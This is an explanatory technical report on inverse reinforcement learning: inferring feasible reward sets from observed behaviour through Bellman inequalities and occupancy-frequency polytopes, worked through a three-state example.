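# Inferring constraints on a reward function from observed behaviour, and choosing which behaviour to request

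## The problem and the terms it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, and the agent tries to maximise the total over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, somebody writes down the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who posed the problem under the name IRL, illustrated it with a household robot in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). The robot sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind up some brown things in a noisy machine and do something complicated with steam and milk, after which the owner seems happy. The robot should infer that coffee is part of what the owner values in the morning.

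Economists and psychologists use a related idea, revealed preference, to infer what people want from what they choose. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), current work on eliciting preferences mostly looks at single decisions, while IRL deals with sequences of them. Sequences make the inference harder because an action can be worth taking for what it brings now or for where it leads, and the observer has to separate the two. For example, someone who walks down a dull corridor every morning may do so only because it leads to the kitchen.

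The learner knows what each action does in each situation and has some record of how a person or system, the demonstrator, behaved. Its task is to find which reward functions could explain that behaviour. There are usually many, so the natural answer is the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with the behaviour under a stated assumption about how well the demonstrator acts. Each new piece of behaviour can shrink this set, and a learner that can choose which behaviour to request can try to shrink it faster. In this report, constraints are limits on what the reward function can be. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) instead takes a reward function as known and infers which states, actions or features are off limits, such as speeds above a legal maximum.

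### Where the problem came from

In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked a version of the question in control engineering: given a control law, what are all the performance indices (in effect, scoring formulas) that it optimises? A control law is a rule that turns the measured state of a machine into a setting of its controls. Kalman gave a complete analysis for the narrow case of a linear system whose properties stay constant, with a linear control law, quadratic losses and a single control variable. Scobee and Sastry trace IRL back to this "inverse problem of optimal control". The name can mislead, because *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses "inverse optimal control" for learning the map from states to actions, which is closer to imitation than to Kalman's question.

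Russell (1998) introduced the reinforcement learning version of the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper for a conference on learning theory. Given measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the physical environment, the problem is to find the reward function that the agent is optimising. According to Arora and Doshi, one use Russell had in mind was building computational models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard to specify by hand. The main difficulty is that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine a single reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit the 1998 paper with this observation.

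Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) published the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They began, as Kalman had, by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, this time in a Markov decision process (the standard model, defined below). Two of their three algorithms assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's entire policy. The third works from a finite set of observed trajectories, which they call the more realistic case. All three assume that the observed behaviour is optimal. This is a strong assumption about people, and Ng and Russell themselves listed suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reports.

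One reason to infer the reward, rather than simply copy the behaviour, is that rewards are awkward to write by hand. Arora and Doshi use the example of a self-driving car that has to merge into heavy freeway traffic and so needs a model of the drivers already there. A designer might give those drivers +1 for any action that reduces the difference in speed between the two cars near the merging point, and −1 for any action that increases it. This reward covers matching speeds but not keeping a safe gap. The designer would have to add a term for each further consideration and weigh it against the others, whereas recordings of real drivers already contain that trade-off.

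The other part is transfer. Ng and Russell, as The Gradient quotes them, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A copied policy may stop working after a small change in the environment, such as actions becoming a little less reliable, whereas a person's reasons for acting usually still apply. This argument is good for the true reward but weaker for a reward that merely fits the recorded behaviour, because two rewards can favour the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another.

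Russell proposed that machines should learn human preferences this way well after the technique was developed. By his account in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he decided in 2014 that the purpose of AI was to improve the overall quality of human experience, but he didn't know how a machine would determine what that was. A few months later, while talking with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he connected the question to his own work from 1998 and realised that a machine uncertain about people's preferences could use a kind of IRL to learn them. He argues against simply programming the preferences in because nobody can list every goal, exception and caveat and weight them all correctly. He compares the danger to King Midas, who got exactly what he had asked for. He told the Future of Life Institute that since we don't seem to know how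 to program the right objective, the robot should learn what people care about by watching and interacting with them.

Russell also acknowledges that human behaviour is so irrational that the preferences beneath it may be very hard to reconstruct, and that preferences change, sometimes with a mood. The basic theory sets both problems aside by assuming a single reward function that stays fixed while the learner watches and, to begin with, a demonstrator who makes no mistakes.

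### Definitions and notation

A Markov decision process, or MDP, has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a reward function. Here both sets are finite. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The environment is the MDP without its reward function, plus a starting distribution p₀(s), which gives the probability of beginning in each state. The learner knows the whole environment unless stated otherwise. The demonstrator is the person or system whose behaviour the learner observes. Many papers use the word "expert", which implies a competence the demonstrator may not have.

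Authors attach rewards in different ways: to states, to pairs of a state and an action, or to whole transitions from one state to another. The choice matters, because a reward that may depend on the action can explain behaviour that no reward on states alone can explain. In what follows the reward depends on the state alone:

R(s) = the reward for spending one step in state s.

The agent collects the reward for its current state on every step, including the first. A reward function for n states is then a list of n numbers, positive or negative, and the task in IRL is to find which lists are consistent with the observed behaviour. When there are too many states for such a list to be manageable, researchers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of a few measurable features of the state, R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s), so only the weights are unknown. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known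 case in which researchers used IRL to learn a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the learned reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action:

π(s) = a, or π(a | s) when the choice is random.

The rule is the same at every step. A trajectory is one recorded run of states and actions:

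τ = (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), …

What a learner can infer depends on whether it observes a policy or a trajectory. A policy covers every state, including those the demonstrator would never reach from its starting state, while a trajectory covers only the states it passed through. If the demonstrator chooses actions at random, a single visit to a state shows one possible action but not the probability of each.

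The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 1/2, a reward of 8 is worth 4 if it comes one step later and 2 if two steps later. Discounting also keeps the total reward finite when behaviour goes on forever.

The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy from then on:

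Vπ(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s.

Everything after the first term is the value of the next state, discounted once. So the same quantity also satisfies an equation that looks only one step ahead, the Bellman equation for the policy (written here for a policy without randomness):

Vπ(s) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) Vπ(s′), with the sum over all next states s′.

The value of an action lets the agent depart from the policy once. It takes some action a in state s, whether or not the policy recommends a, and follows the policy afterwards:

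Qπ(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′).

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this same form, with the reward defined on the state. R(s) is the same for every action available in s, so two actions in that state can differ in value only through the states they lead to.

Occupancy frequencies describe a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy frequency of a state is the expected number of visits to it, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ of a visit:

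dπ(s) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s), with the sum over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

Summed over all states, these frequencies equal 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Arora and Doshi call them "state-visitation frequencies". A finer version, dπ(s, a), counts visits to a state together with the action taken there. The expected value of the policy from the starting distribution is Σ dπ(s)R(s), the sum of each state's frequency times its reward. The frequencies depend on the environment and the policy but not on the reward, so the learner can compute them before it knows anything about what the demonstrator wants.

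Last comes optimality. A policy π is optimal for a reward function if no other policy does better from any state:

Vπ(s) ≥ Vπ′(s) for every state s and every policy π′.

Every finite MDP with γ below 1 has at least one optimal policy and may have several. In the most extreme case, all states have the same reward, so every policy has the same expected return and is optimal.

For a fixed policy, Vπ and Qπ are weighted sums of the unknown rewards, with weights that the learner can calculate from the environment. A statement such as "this action was at least as good as that one" is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards, which the learner can handle with linear algebra and linear programming.

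### The running example

The examples from here on use one small environment. It has three states, 1, 2 and 3, with unknown rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃. The agent has two actions in each state. "Stay" keeps it where it is, and "Go" moves it from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. Transitions are deterministic, so each transition probability is 0 or 1. The discount factor is 1/2.

Two actions in each of three states make eight possible deterministic policies. The demonstrator follows this one:

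| State | Reward | Demonstrator's action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r₁ | go | 2 |
| 2 | r₂ | go | 3 |
| 3 | r₃ | stay | 3 |

The learner knows everything in the table except the three rewards in the middle. It can still express each state's value to the demonstrator in terms of those unknown rewards.

State 3 is the easiest place to start, because the demonstrator never leaves it. The value of state 3 is its reward plus half of its own value again, V₃ = r₃ + V₃/2. Subtracting V₃/2 from both sides and doubling gives

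V₃ = 2r₃.

From state 2 the demonstrator collects r₂ and moves to state 3, whose value counts for half:

V₂ = r₂ + V₃/2 = r₂ + r₃.

From state 1 it collects r₁ and moves to state 2:

V₁ = r₁ + V₂/2 = r₁ + r₂/2 + r₃/2.

Following the demonstrator step by step gives the same result. It starts in state 1 and receives r₁ at full weight, r₂ at weight 1/2, and then r₃ at weights 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2.

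## Constraints from a known policy

With the three values V₁, V₂ and V₃, the learner can compare what the demonstrator did in each state with what it could have done instead. In state 1 the demonstrator goes to state 2. The alternative is to stay in state 1 for one step and then carry on as before. Both options pay r₁ now and differ only in where the agent stands one step later. So going is at least as good as staying if, and only if, state 2 is worth at least as much as state 1:

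V₂ ≥ V₁, or r₂ + r₃ ≥ r₁ + r₂/2 + r₃/2.

Collecting terms and doubling gives r₂ + r₃ ≥ 2r₁. This is a Bellman inequality, a condition that the observed action in some state is worth at least as much as an alternative. The other two states give one each:

| State | Observed action | Alternative | Values | Inequality in the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to 2 | stay in 1 | V₂ ≥ V₁ | r₂ + r₃ ≥ 2r₁ |
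| 2 | go to 3 | stay in 2 | V₃ ≥ V₂ | r₃ ≥ r₂ |
| 3 | stay in 3 | go to 1 | V₃ ≥ V₁ | 3r₃ ≥ 2r₁ + r₂ |

The inequality for state 1 requires r₁ to be at most the average of r₂ and r₃. It doesn't require r₂ to exceed r₁. With rewards (1, 0, 3), for instance, the demonstrator gives up a reward of 1 and passes through a state with no reward because state 3 makes up for it. With rewards (2, 0, 3), staying in state 1 forever is better, since it is worth 4 and the demonstrator's route is worth 2 + 0 + 3/2 = 3.5.

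The inequality for state 3 follows from the other two, because V₃ ≥ V₂ and V₂ ≥ V₁ imply V₃ ≥ V₁. It can also be derived from the rewards. Adding r₂ to both sides of 2r₁ ≤ r₂ + r₃ gives 2r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2r₂ + r₃, and since r₂ ≤ r₃, the right-hand side is at most 3r₃.

A reward function here is a point in three-dimensional space, with coordinates r₁, r₂ and r₃. Each inequality keeps the points on one side of a plane through the origin. The rewards that satisfy all the inequalities form a wedge bounded by two of these planes. Its faces meet along the line r₁ = r₂ = r₃, where all states are equally good.

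### Why single changes are enough

In each of the three comparisons, the agent departs from the policy once and then returns to it. To be optimal, the demonstrator's policy must also do at least as well as policies that differ from it in every state. Checking this directly means comparing it with every other policy. In lecture slides for a course at the University of Waterloo, Poupart (2018) notes that listing all the policies is impractical. The running example has only eight, but an environment with 100 states and four actions has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰.

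Luckily the single changes already cover all of them. Suppose that no single change helps, so that for every state s and action a

V(s) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)V(s′),

where V is the value under the demonstrator's policy. Now take an agent that departs from the policy on each of its first ten steps and then returns to it. Its tenth departure is a single change followed by the demonstrator's policy, so by assumption the agent loses nothing by dropping it. The ninth departure is then the last one, and the agent can drop that too. Working backwards, it can drop all ten without loss. The same goes for any finite number of departures.

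The remaining case is an agent that never returns to the policy. If a second agent behaves identically for n steps and then returns, their totals differ only in rewards that arrive after n steps, and discounting shrinks that difference towards zero as n grows. If departing forever had an advantage of 0.1, then departing for long enough and then returning would have an advantage of at least 0.05, which the previous paragraph rules out. So no policy beats the demonstrator's.

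Conversely, if changing the action once in some state raised that state's value, the agent would get a better policy by making that change on every visit, so the original policy would not be optimal. A policy is therefore optimal if and only if no single change of action in any state raises that state's value.

Linear programming offers another way to see this, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the starting point for its method. Suppose a list of numbers v(s), one per state, is such that v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)v(s′) is at least the reward for every state and action. Then no policy can earn more than v(s) from state s. If the demonstrator's own values satisfy these conditions, the demonstrator's policy is therefore optimal.

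For example, the rewards (1, 2, 4) give the demonstrator's policy values of 4, 6 and 8. We can confirm that this policy is optimal by checking six inequalities, one for each state and action, without evaluating the other seven policies. Staying in state 1 gives 4 − 4/2 = 2, which is at least the reward of 1, and going gives 4 − 6/2 = 1, which equals it. The other four inequalities also hold, with equality for the observed actions.

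### The general condition

Ng and Russell's theorem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* puts all the single-change comparisons into one formula. Suppose that the observed policy is deterministic, and relabel the actions so that the observed action has the same name, "best", in every state. In the running example "best" means go in states 1 and 2 and stay in state 3. The formula needs these ingredients:

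- P_best is a table of transition probabilities with one row for each state and one column for each possible next state. Row s contains the probabilities of landing in each state after taking the observed action in s.
- P_a is the same table for an alternative action a.
- R and V are columns listing the reward and the value of each state.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves a column unchanged when it multiplies it.

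The Bellman equation for the demonstrator's policy is V = R + γP_best V. Moving the V terms to one side gives (I − γP_best)V = R, so

V = (I − γP_best)⁻¹R.

The inverse always exists when γ is below 1. Next, the observed action has to be at least as good as a in every state:

R + γP_best V ≥ R + γP_a V.

The sign ≥ applies row by row, and R cancels. Dividing by γ (which must be above zero, or the future doesn't matter and every action is equally good) leaves P_best V ≥ P_a V, the form in which Oh derives the result. Substituting the expression for V gives the condition on the rewards alone:

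(P_best − P_a)(I − γP_best)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative action a.

The inverse matrix looks forbidding but has a simple meaning. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expand it as the sum I + γP_best + γ²P_best² + …. The power P_bestᵗ gives the probability of being in each state after t steps, so the sum counts discounted visits. For the running example it is

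| Starting state | Visits to 1 | Visits to 2 | Visits to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Multiplying each row by the rewards gives V₁, V₂ and V₃ again. These counts are occupancy frequencies, which the next section uses directly.

The other factor, P_best − P_a, shows how the choice of action changes the next state. In state 1, going instead of staying puts the agent in state 2 rather than state 1, so the row is (−1, 1, 0). Multiplying this row by the table gives the visits starting from state 2 minus those starting from state 1, or (−1, 1/2, 1/2). The inequality is −r₁ + r₂/2 + r₃/2 ≥ 0, as before.

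Some authors skip the relabelling. Course slides from Brown University (2024) use one matrix for the observed policy and, for each action a, one for taking a in every state. The inequalities are the same, except that whenever a happens to be the observed action the row reads 0 ≥ 0. With |S| states and |A| actions there are |S||A| rows in all, and |S| of them are empty in this way. The learner is left with

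|S|(|A| − 1) inequalities.

The running example has three inequalities, and the environment with 100 states and four actions has 300. Fewer may matter, since some may follow from others, as the one for state 3 did. R = 0 always satisfies all the inequalities, so linear programming software that searches for a reward will need a further criterion for choosing which solution to return.

State rewards can explain some behaviour only if every state has the same reward. If the demonstrator chose to go in all three states, circling forever, the inequalities would be V₂ ≥ V₁, V₃ ≥ V₂ and V₁ ≥ V₃. These can hold together only if all three values are equal, which means the three rewards are equal too. Staying in every state leads to the same conclusion. The other six policies correspond one-to-one with the six possible orders of the three values, and each is the only optimal policy for some rewards.

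Komanduru and Honorio classify inverse problems by treating each inequality's coefficients as a point and asking whether some plane through the origin has all the points on one side. They distinguish three cases. In the first, no non-zero reward fits. In the second, every non-zero reward that fits makes some alternative tie with the observed policy. In the third, infinitely many rewards fit, including some that make the observed policy strictly best. The first case can't occur when rewards are assigned to states, because a constant reward always fits. The circling demonstrator belongs to the second case, and the running example to the third.

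### Rewards that depend on the action

A demonstrator who circles forever might simply enjoy moving. No reward on states alone can express this, but a reward R(s, a) on pairs of a state and an action can. The reward no longer cancels from the comparison, so the Bellman inequality becomes

V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)V(s′),

with equality when a is the observed action. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, turned this test into a recipe for writing down every feasible reward. A reward is feasible if and only if there are numbers V(s), positive or negative, and penalties ζ(s, a), never negative, such that

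R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)V(s′) − ζ(s, a),

where the penalty is zero for every action the demonstrator takes.

The first two terms are the value of the state minus the discounted value of what follows action a. Their difference is the immediate reward that would make a as good as the observed action. The penalty lowers the reward below that level by the amount a is worse than the observed action.

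Any reward of this form makes the demonstrator optimal. The demonstrator's actions carry no penalty, so the chosen V satisfies the Bellman equation for its policy, and every other action falls short of V(s) by its penalty, as optimality requires. Conversely, every reward that makes the demonstrator optimal has this form. If V is the demonstrator's value function and each penalty is the shortfall V(s) − Q(s, a), rearranging the definition of Q gives the formula.

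Here is the recipe with V = (4, 6, 8) in the running example:

| State | Action | V(s) minus half the next value | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | stay | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | go | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | stay | 6 − 3 = 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | stay | 8 − 4 = 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | go | 8 − 2 = 6 | 2 | 4 |

These are the only penalties that give both actions in each state the same reward, so the table reproduces the state rewards (1, 2, 4). Raising the penalty for staying in state 1 from 1 to 5 would lower the reward for that action to −3 without changing what the demonstrator does. As Metelli and colleagues point out, watching someone take an action shows that the action is optimal but not how bad the alternatives are.

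Ng and Russell's condition is the special case in which the reward cannot depend on the action. The penalty must then equal γ times the difference between the expected next value under the observed action and under the alternative. Requiring the penalty to be non-negative gives their condition, P_best V ≥ P_a V.

Allowing rewards on actions makes the behaviour much less informative. In the running example there are six rewards to choose, and the recipe has six free numbers: three values of any size and three non-negative penalties. The order of the values no longer matters. Any policy, including circling forever, is optimal under some reward, and it is the only optimal policy if all the penalties are positive. A learner who assumes that rewards depend only on states gets a smaller feasible set, but the set is smaller partly because of that assumption. If the demonstrator also cares about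 actions, the true reward may lie outside the set.

The same formula holds when the task ends after a fixed number of steps H, as Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed. There is no discount, and the policy, reward and values may all change from step to step:

R_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ T(s′ | s, a)V_{h+1}(s′) − ζ_h(s, a), with V_{H+1} = 0.

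The sign before the sum should be a minus. Lindner and colleagues print a plus in the statement of the result, but the line just before it in their proof has a minus. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) also use a minus when they restate the formula in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

No states follow the final action of a task, so if the reward depends only on the state, every final action is equally good and observing the demonstrator's choice gives the learner no information. If the reward may also depend on the action, the learner can infer that no alternative final action has a higher reward than the one the demonstrator chose.

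### Demonstrators who choose at random

An optimal demonstrator may choose at random between actions only if they are equally good. If one were worse, taking it even occasionally would lower the total reward. So whenever the learner sees the demonstrator use two actions in the same state, the inequality between their values becomes an equality.

Suppose that in state 2 the demonstrator tosses a coin between going and staying, and otherwise behaves as before. Going leads to state 3 and staying leads back to state 2, so both actions can be optimal only if V₃ = V₂. State 2 is therefore worth 2r₃, like state 3, and its next state is always worth 2r₃ too, so r₂ = r₃. The inequality for state 1 then reduces to r₁ ≤ r₂, which leaves only one face of the wedge.

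A demonstrator who stays in state 2 half the time gives the same equality as one who stays there once in a thousand visits. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli state formally that the feasible set depends on whether the demonstrator ever plays an action, not on how often. A demonstrator who randomises is therefore more informative than one who doesn't, provided that the demonstrator is optimal. If the one stay in a thousand was a mistake, the learner will wrongly conclude that the two states are equally rewarding.

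Randomising also makes the behaviour harder to record in full. A learner that knows one action the demonstrator uses in each state can write down inequalities that every feasible reward satisfies. To get the equalities as well, it has to know every action the demonstrator uses, which Metelli and colleagues (2021) describe as the more demanding task. A deterministic demonstrator uses only one action in each state, so the two requirements are the same.

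### What the learner has to know

The derivation used the discount factor, the transition probabilities, the demonstrator's action in every state and the assumption that each action was optimal. An error in any of these can change the inequalities.

The discount factor is the easiest to test in the example. Leaving γ as a symbol, the inequality for state 1 becomes

r₁ ≤ (1 − γ)r₂ + γr₃.

The right-hand side is an average of r₂ and r₃, with more weight on r₃ the more the demonstrator cares about the future. The inequality for state 2 is r₃ ≥ r₂ whatever the discount, so only one face of the wedge moves. With r₂ = 0 and r₃ = 3, the largest r₁ consistent with the behaviour is

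| Discount factor | Largest r₁ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 |

Suppose the true rewards are (2, 0, 3) and the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.9. Leaving state 1 is then the right choice, because 2 is below 2.7. A learner who assumes 0.5 calculates a limit of 1.5 and rejects the true reward. The opposite error, assuming 0.9 when the truth is 0.5, keeps rewards such as (2, 0, 3) that cannot explain the behaviour. The low guess is more harmful here, because no further data processed with the same discount factor will bring the true reward back. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise treat the assumed time horizon as critical to the accuracy of the estimated reward.

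Errors in the transition probabilities matter less when some reward can satisfy the inequalities by a wide margin. Komanduru and Honorio studied a learner that estimates these probabilities from samples and then picks one reward that satisfies every inequality by some margin. They define β as the largest margin by which any reward can satisfy all the inequalities when the absolute values of its entries sum to 1. If no coefficient in the estimated inequalities is off by more than β/2, the chosen reward also makes the observed policy optimal under the true transitions. In the running example β is 2/3, reached by the rewards (−1/3, 0, 2/3), so the policy stays optimal with errors of up to 1/3 in the coefficients. The number of samples that guarantees small enough errors grows with 1/β², and β is hard to know in advance.

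This guarantee covers only a single, carefully chosen reward. The feasible set as a whole can be much more sensitive to estimation errors. In an example from Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, the demonstrator's action leads to state A with probability just above one half, and otherwise to state B. The learner estimates the probability of A as just below one half. The alternative action leads to each state half the time, so the true probabilities imply that A is at least as rewarding as B, and the estimated ones imply the reverse. However small the error, some reward in the true feasible set is at least 1 away from every reward in the estimated set, on a scale from −1 to 1. Metelli et al. prove that this jump cannot happen if rewards may depend on the state, the action and the time step, because a small change in the reward for an action can then offset a small error in where it leads. Restricting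 what rewards may depend on, which made the behaviour more informative, also made the inference more sensitive to errors.

Each inequality assumes that the demonstrator acted optimally in that state. If leaving state 1 was a mistake, the correct inequality is 2r₁ ≥ r₂ + r₃, which selects the other side of the same plane. The method cannot give a doubtful action less weight.

Finally, the learner needs to see an action in every state. *Reward Compatibility* (2025), a paper on scaling IRL to large environments, argues that learning the feasible set efficiently requires knowing exactly which actions the demonstrator uses in every state. In the running example, a demonstrator who starts in state 3 never leaves it, so the learner sees an action in only one of the three states. Even for state 3, the learner cannot write the inequality in its present form, because V₁ depends on what the demonstrator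 would do in states 1 and 2.

One response is to require the demonstrator's actions to be optimal only in states it has some chance of visiting. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) defines the feasible set this way, since behaviour in other states doesn't affect what the demonstrator earns. If the demonstrator starts in state 3, the rewards (2, 0, 3) become feasible again at a discount of 1/2. Staying in state 3 is worth 6, while the best plan that leaves is to go to state 1 and remain there, which is worth 3 + 4/2 = 5. Leaving state 1 is still a mistake under these rewards, but the demonstrator never gets there.

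## Constraints from occupancy frequencies and trajectories

A demonstrator that never enters some states leaves gaps in the Bellman inequalities, but its behaviour still shows how often it visits each state. The learner can use these frequencies to write a different set of inequalities, which compare whole policies by their expected return from the start.

### Comparing whole policies

The return of a policy is its expected value from the starting distribution, which is the sum of each state's occupancy frequency times its reward. If r is the list of rewards and d the list of frequencies, this sum is their dot product, r·d. The demonstrator's policy is optimal from its starting point exactly when

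r·d_dem ≥ r·d for every achievable list d,

where d_dem is the demonstrator's own list. Each comparison is linear in the rewards, as the Bellman inequalities were, but now the learner doesn't need to know what the demonstrator would do in places it never goes.

Let the demonstrator in the running example start in state 1, so that its frequencies are (1, 1/2, 1/2) and its return is V₁ = r₁ + r₂/2 + r₃/2. Every other deterministic policy produces one of three patterns:

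| Alternative from state 1 | Frequencies | Return | The demonstrator does at least as well if |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay in 1 | (2, 0, 0) | 2r₁ | r₂ + r₃ ≥ 2r₁ |
| go to 2 and stay | (1, 1, 0) | r₁ + r₂ | r₃ ≥ r₂ |
| circle forever | (8/7, 4/7, 2/7) | (8r₁ + 4r₂ + 2r₃)/7 | 3r₃ ≥ 2r₁ + r₂ |

An agent that circles through the three states returns to state 1 every third step. Its visits to state 1 have weights 1, 1/8, 1/64 and so on, which add up to 8/7. It reaches state 2 one step later each time and state 3 two steps later, so their total weights are a half and a quarter of state 1's.

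The last column repeats the three Bellman inequalities exactly. We'll see below why that happens here and when it fails.

The eight deterministic policies produce only four different lists of frequencies. An agent that stays in state 1 forever never uses its choices for states 2 and 3, so the four policies that differ only in those choices share the list (2, 0, 0). *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) treats such policies as equivalent, because policies that differ only in states they cannot reach have identical frequencies.

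### The polytope of achievable frequencies

The condition requires a comparison with every achievable list, including those of policies that randomise, so there are infinitely many comparisons. To reduce them to a finite number, we need to know which lists an agent can achieve.

An agent cannot spend time in a state without arriving there. For every state s′, the frequencies must therefore satisfy

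Σₐ d(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)d(s, a), with the second sum over all states s and actions a.

The left side is the discounted visits to s′. The right side is the chance of starting in s′ plus the arrivals from every state, including s′ itself, discounted by one step. In the running example, the demonstrator's frequency is 1/2 in both state 2 and state 3. Half of the frequency in state 2 arrives in state 3, contributing 1/4, and half of the frequency in state 3 carries over, contributing the other 1/4. This equation is the flow-conservation constraint, and *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the frequencies that satisfy it, rather than the policy, as the primary solution of an MDP.

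Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the frequencies of some policy. As *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, we can recover that policy by dividing:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ d(s, a′), with the sum over all actions a′.

Where the agent never goes, this reads 0/0, and any action will do.

Finitely many linear equations and inequalities describe the achievable lists, and each list's entries add up to 1/(1 − γ), so none can grow without limit. The lists therefore form a polytope, the higher-dimensional version of a polygon, with finitely many corners. Because r·d is linear in d, it reaches its maximum over the polytope at a corner, so the learner only has to compare the demonstrator's list with those at the corners.

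The corners are the frequency lists of the deterministic policies. Suppose a deterministic policy's list is the average of two achievable lists. That list has a zero for every state-action pair the policy doesn't use, and two non-negative numbers average to zero only if both are zero. So the policies behind the two lists take the same actions in the same states, and both lists equal the deterministic policy's list, which is therefore a corner. Conversely, every corner of a polytope is the unique maximum of some linear function, which here is a reward on states and actions. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so the corner is that policy's list. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) contains the full proof.

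The running example has six pairs of a state and an action and three flow equations, which leaves three dimensions. The four patterns are the corners of a tetrahedron. A reward on states alone depends only on the total time in each state, so for such rewards we can flatten the tetrahedron onto the plane where the three totals add up to 2. Its shadow is a triangle, because the circling policy lands inside:

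(8/7, 4/7, 2/7) = 1/7 × (2, 0, 0) + 2/7 × (1, 1, 0) + 4/7 × (1, 1/2, 1/2).

Circling earns a weighted average of what the other three policies earn, whatever the rewards on states. It can therefore be optimal only if all three tie with it, which is why only equal rewards could explain the circling demonstrator in the previous section. If a demonstrator's policy is at one corner and earns at least as much as the policies at the other two, it also earns at least as much as circling, so the third inequality was necessarily redundant. If rewards can depend on actions, the set of occupancy frequencies is not flattened, and circling is a corner too.

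Flattening has another drawback. One can recover a policy from the frequencies of its state-action pairs, but not from its state frequencies alone. For example, the circling policy has state frequencies of (8/7, 4/7, 2/7), and so does a policy that leaves state 1 three times in four, leaves state 2 half the time and always stays in state 3. Recording the actions taken in each state would distinguish them. A commenter on the blog post *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which describes the same polytope, objected that one cannot recover a policy from its frequencies, but the post uses state-action frequencies, so the objection doesn't apply.

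### The feasible rewards form a cone

We can now describe the feasible reward set as a shape. It contains every r such that

r·(d_dem − d) ≥ 0 for every d in the polytope.

Geometers call this set the normal cone of the polytope at d_dem. Kim and colleagues define the feasible set as this cone, apart from rescaling the frequencies and rewards so that each list adds up to 1. If a reward is drawn as an arrow, the best policies under it are the points of the polytope that lie furthest in the arrow's direction, and the cone contains every arrow for which no point lies further than the demonstrator's. It is a cone because doubling a feasible reward or adding two feasible rewards gives another feasible reward.

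How much the behaviour reveals depends on where d_dem lies. A sharp corner is the furthest point for more directions than a blunt one. In two dimensions, the angle of the cone is exactly 180° minus the angle of the corner. The triangle in the running example has angles of 30° at (2, 0, 0), 60° at (1, 1, 0) and 90° at the demonstrator's point, so the cones measure 150°, 120° and 90°. These add up to 360° because every direction has a furthest point.

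If the demonstrator's point lies on an edge, every feasible reward must give the two ends of that edge the same return. The demonstrator who tossed a coin in state 2 has frequencies (1, 2/3, 1/3), which lie on the edge between staying in state 2 and moving on to state 3. The cone there contains only rewards with r₂ = r₃, the same constraint that the Bellman inequalities gave. At an interior point, the cone contains only rewards under which every policy has the same return.

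### Recovering the Bellman inequalities

The link between the two sets of inequalities is the list of numbers v(s) from the previous section, one per state, that satisfy

v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a)v(s′) ≥ R(s) for every state s and action a.

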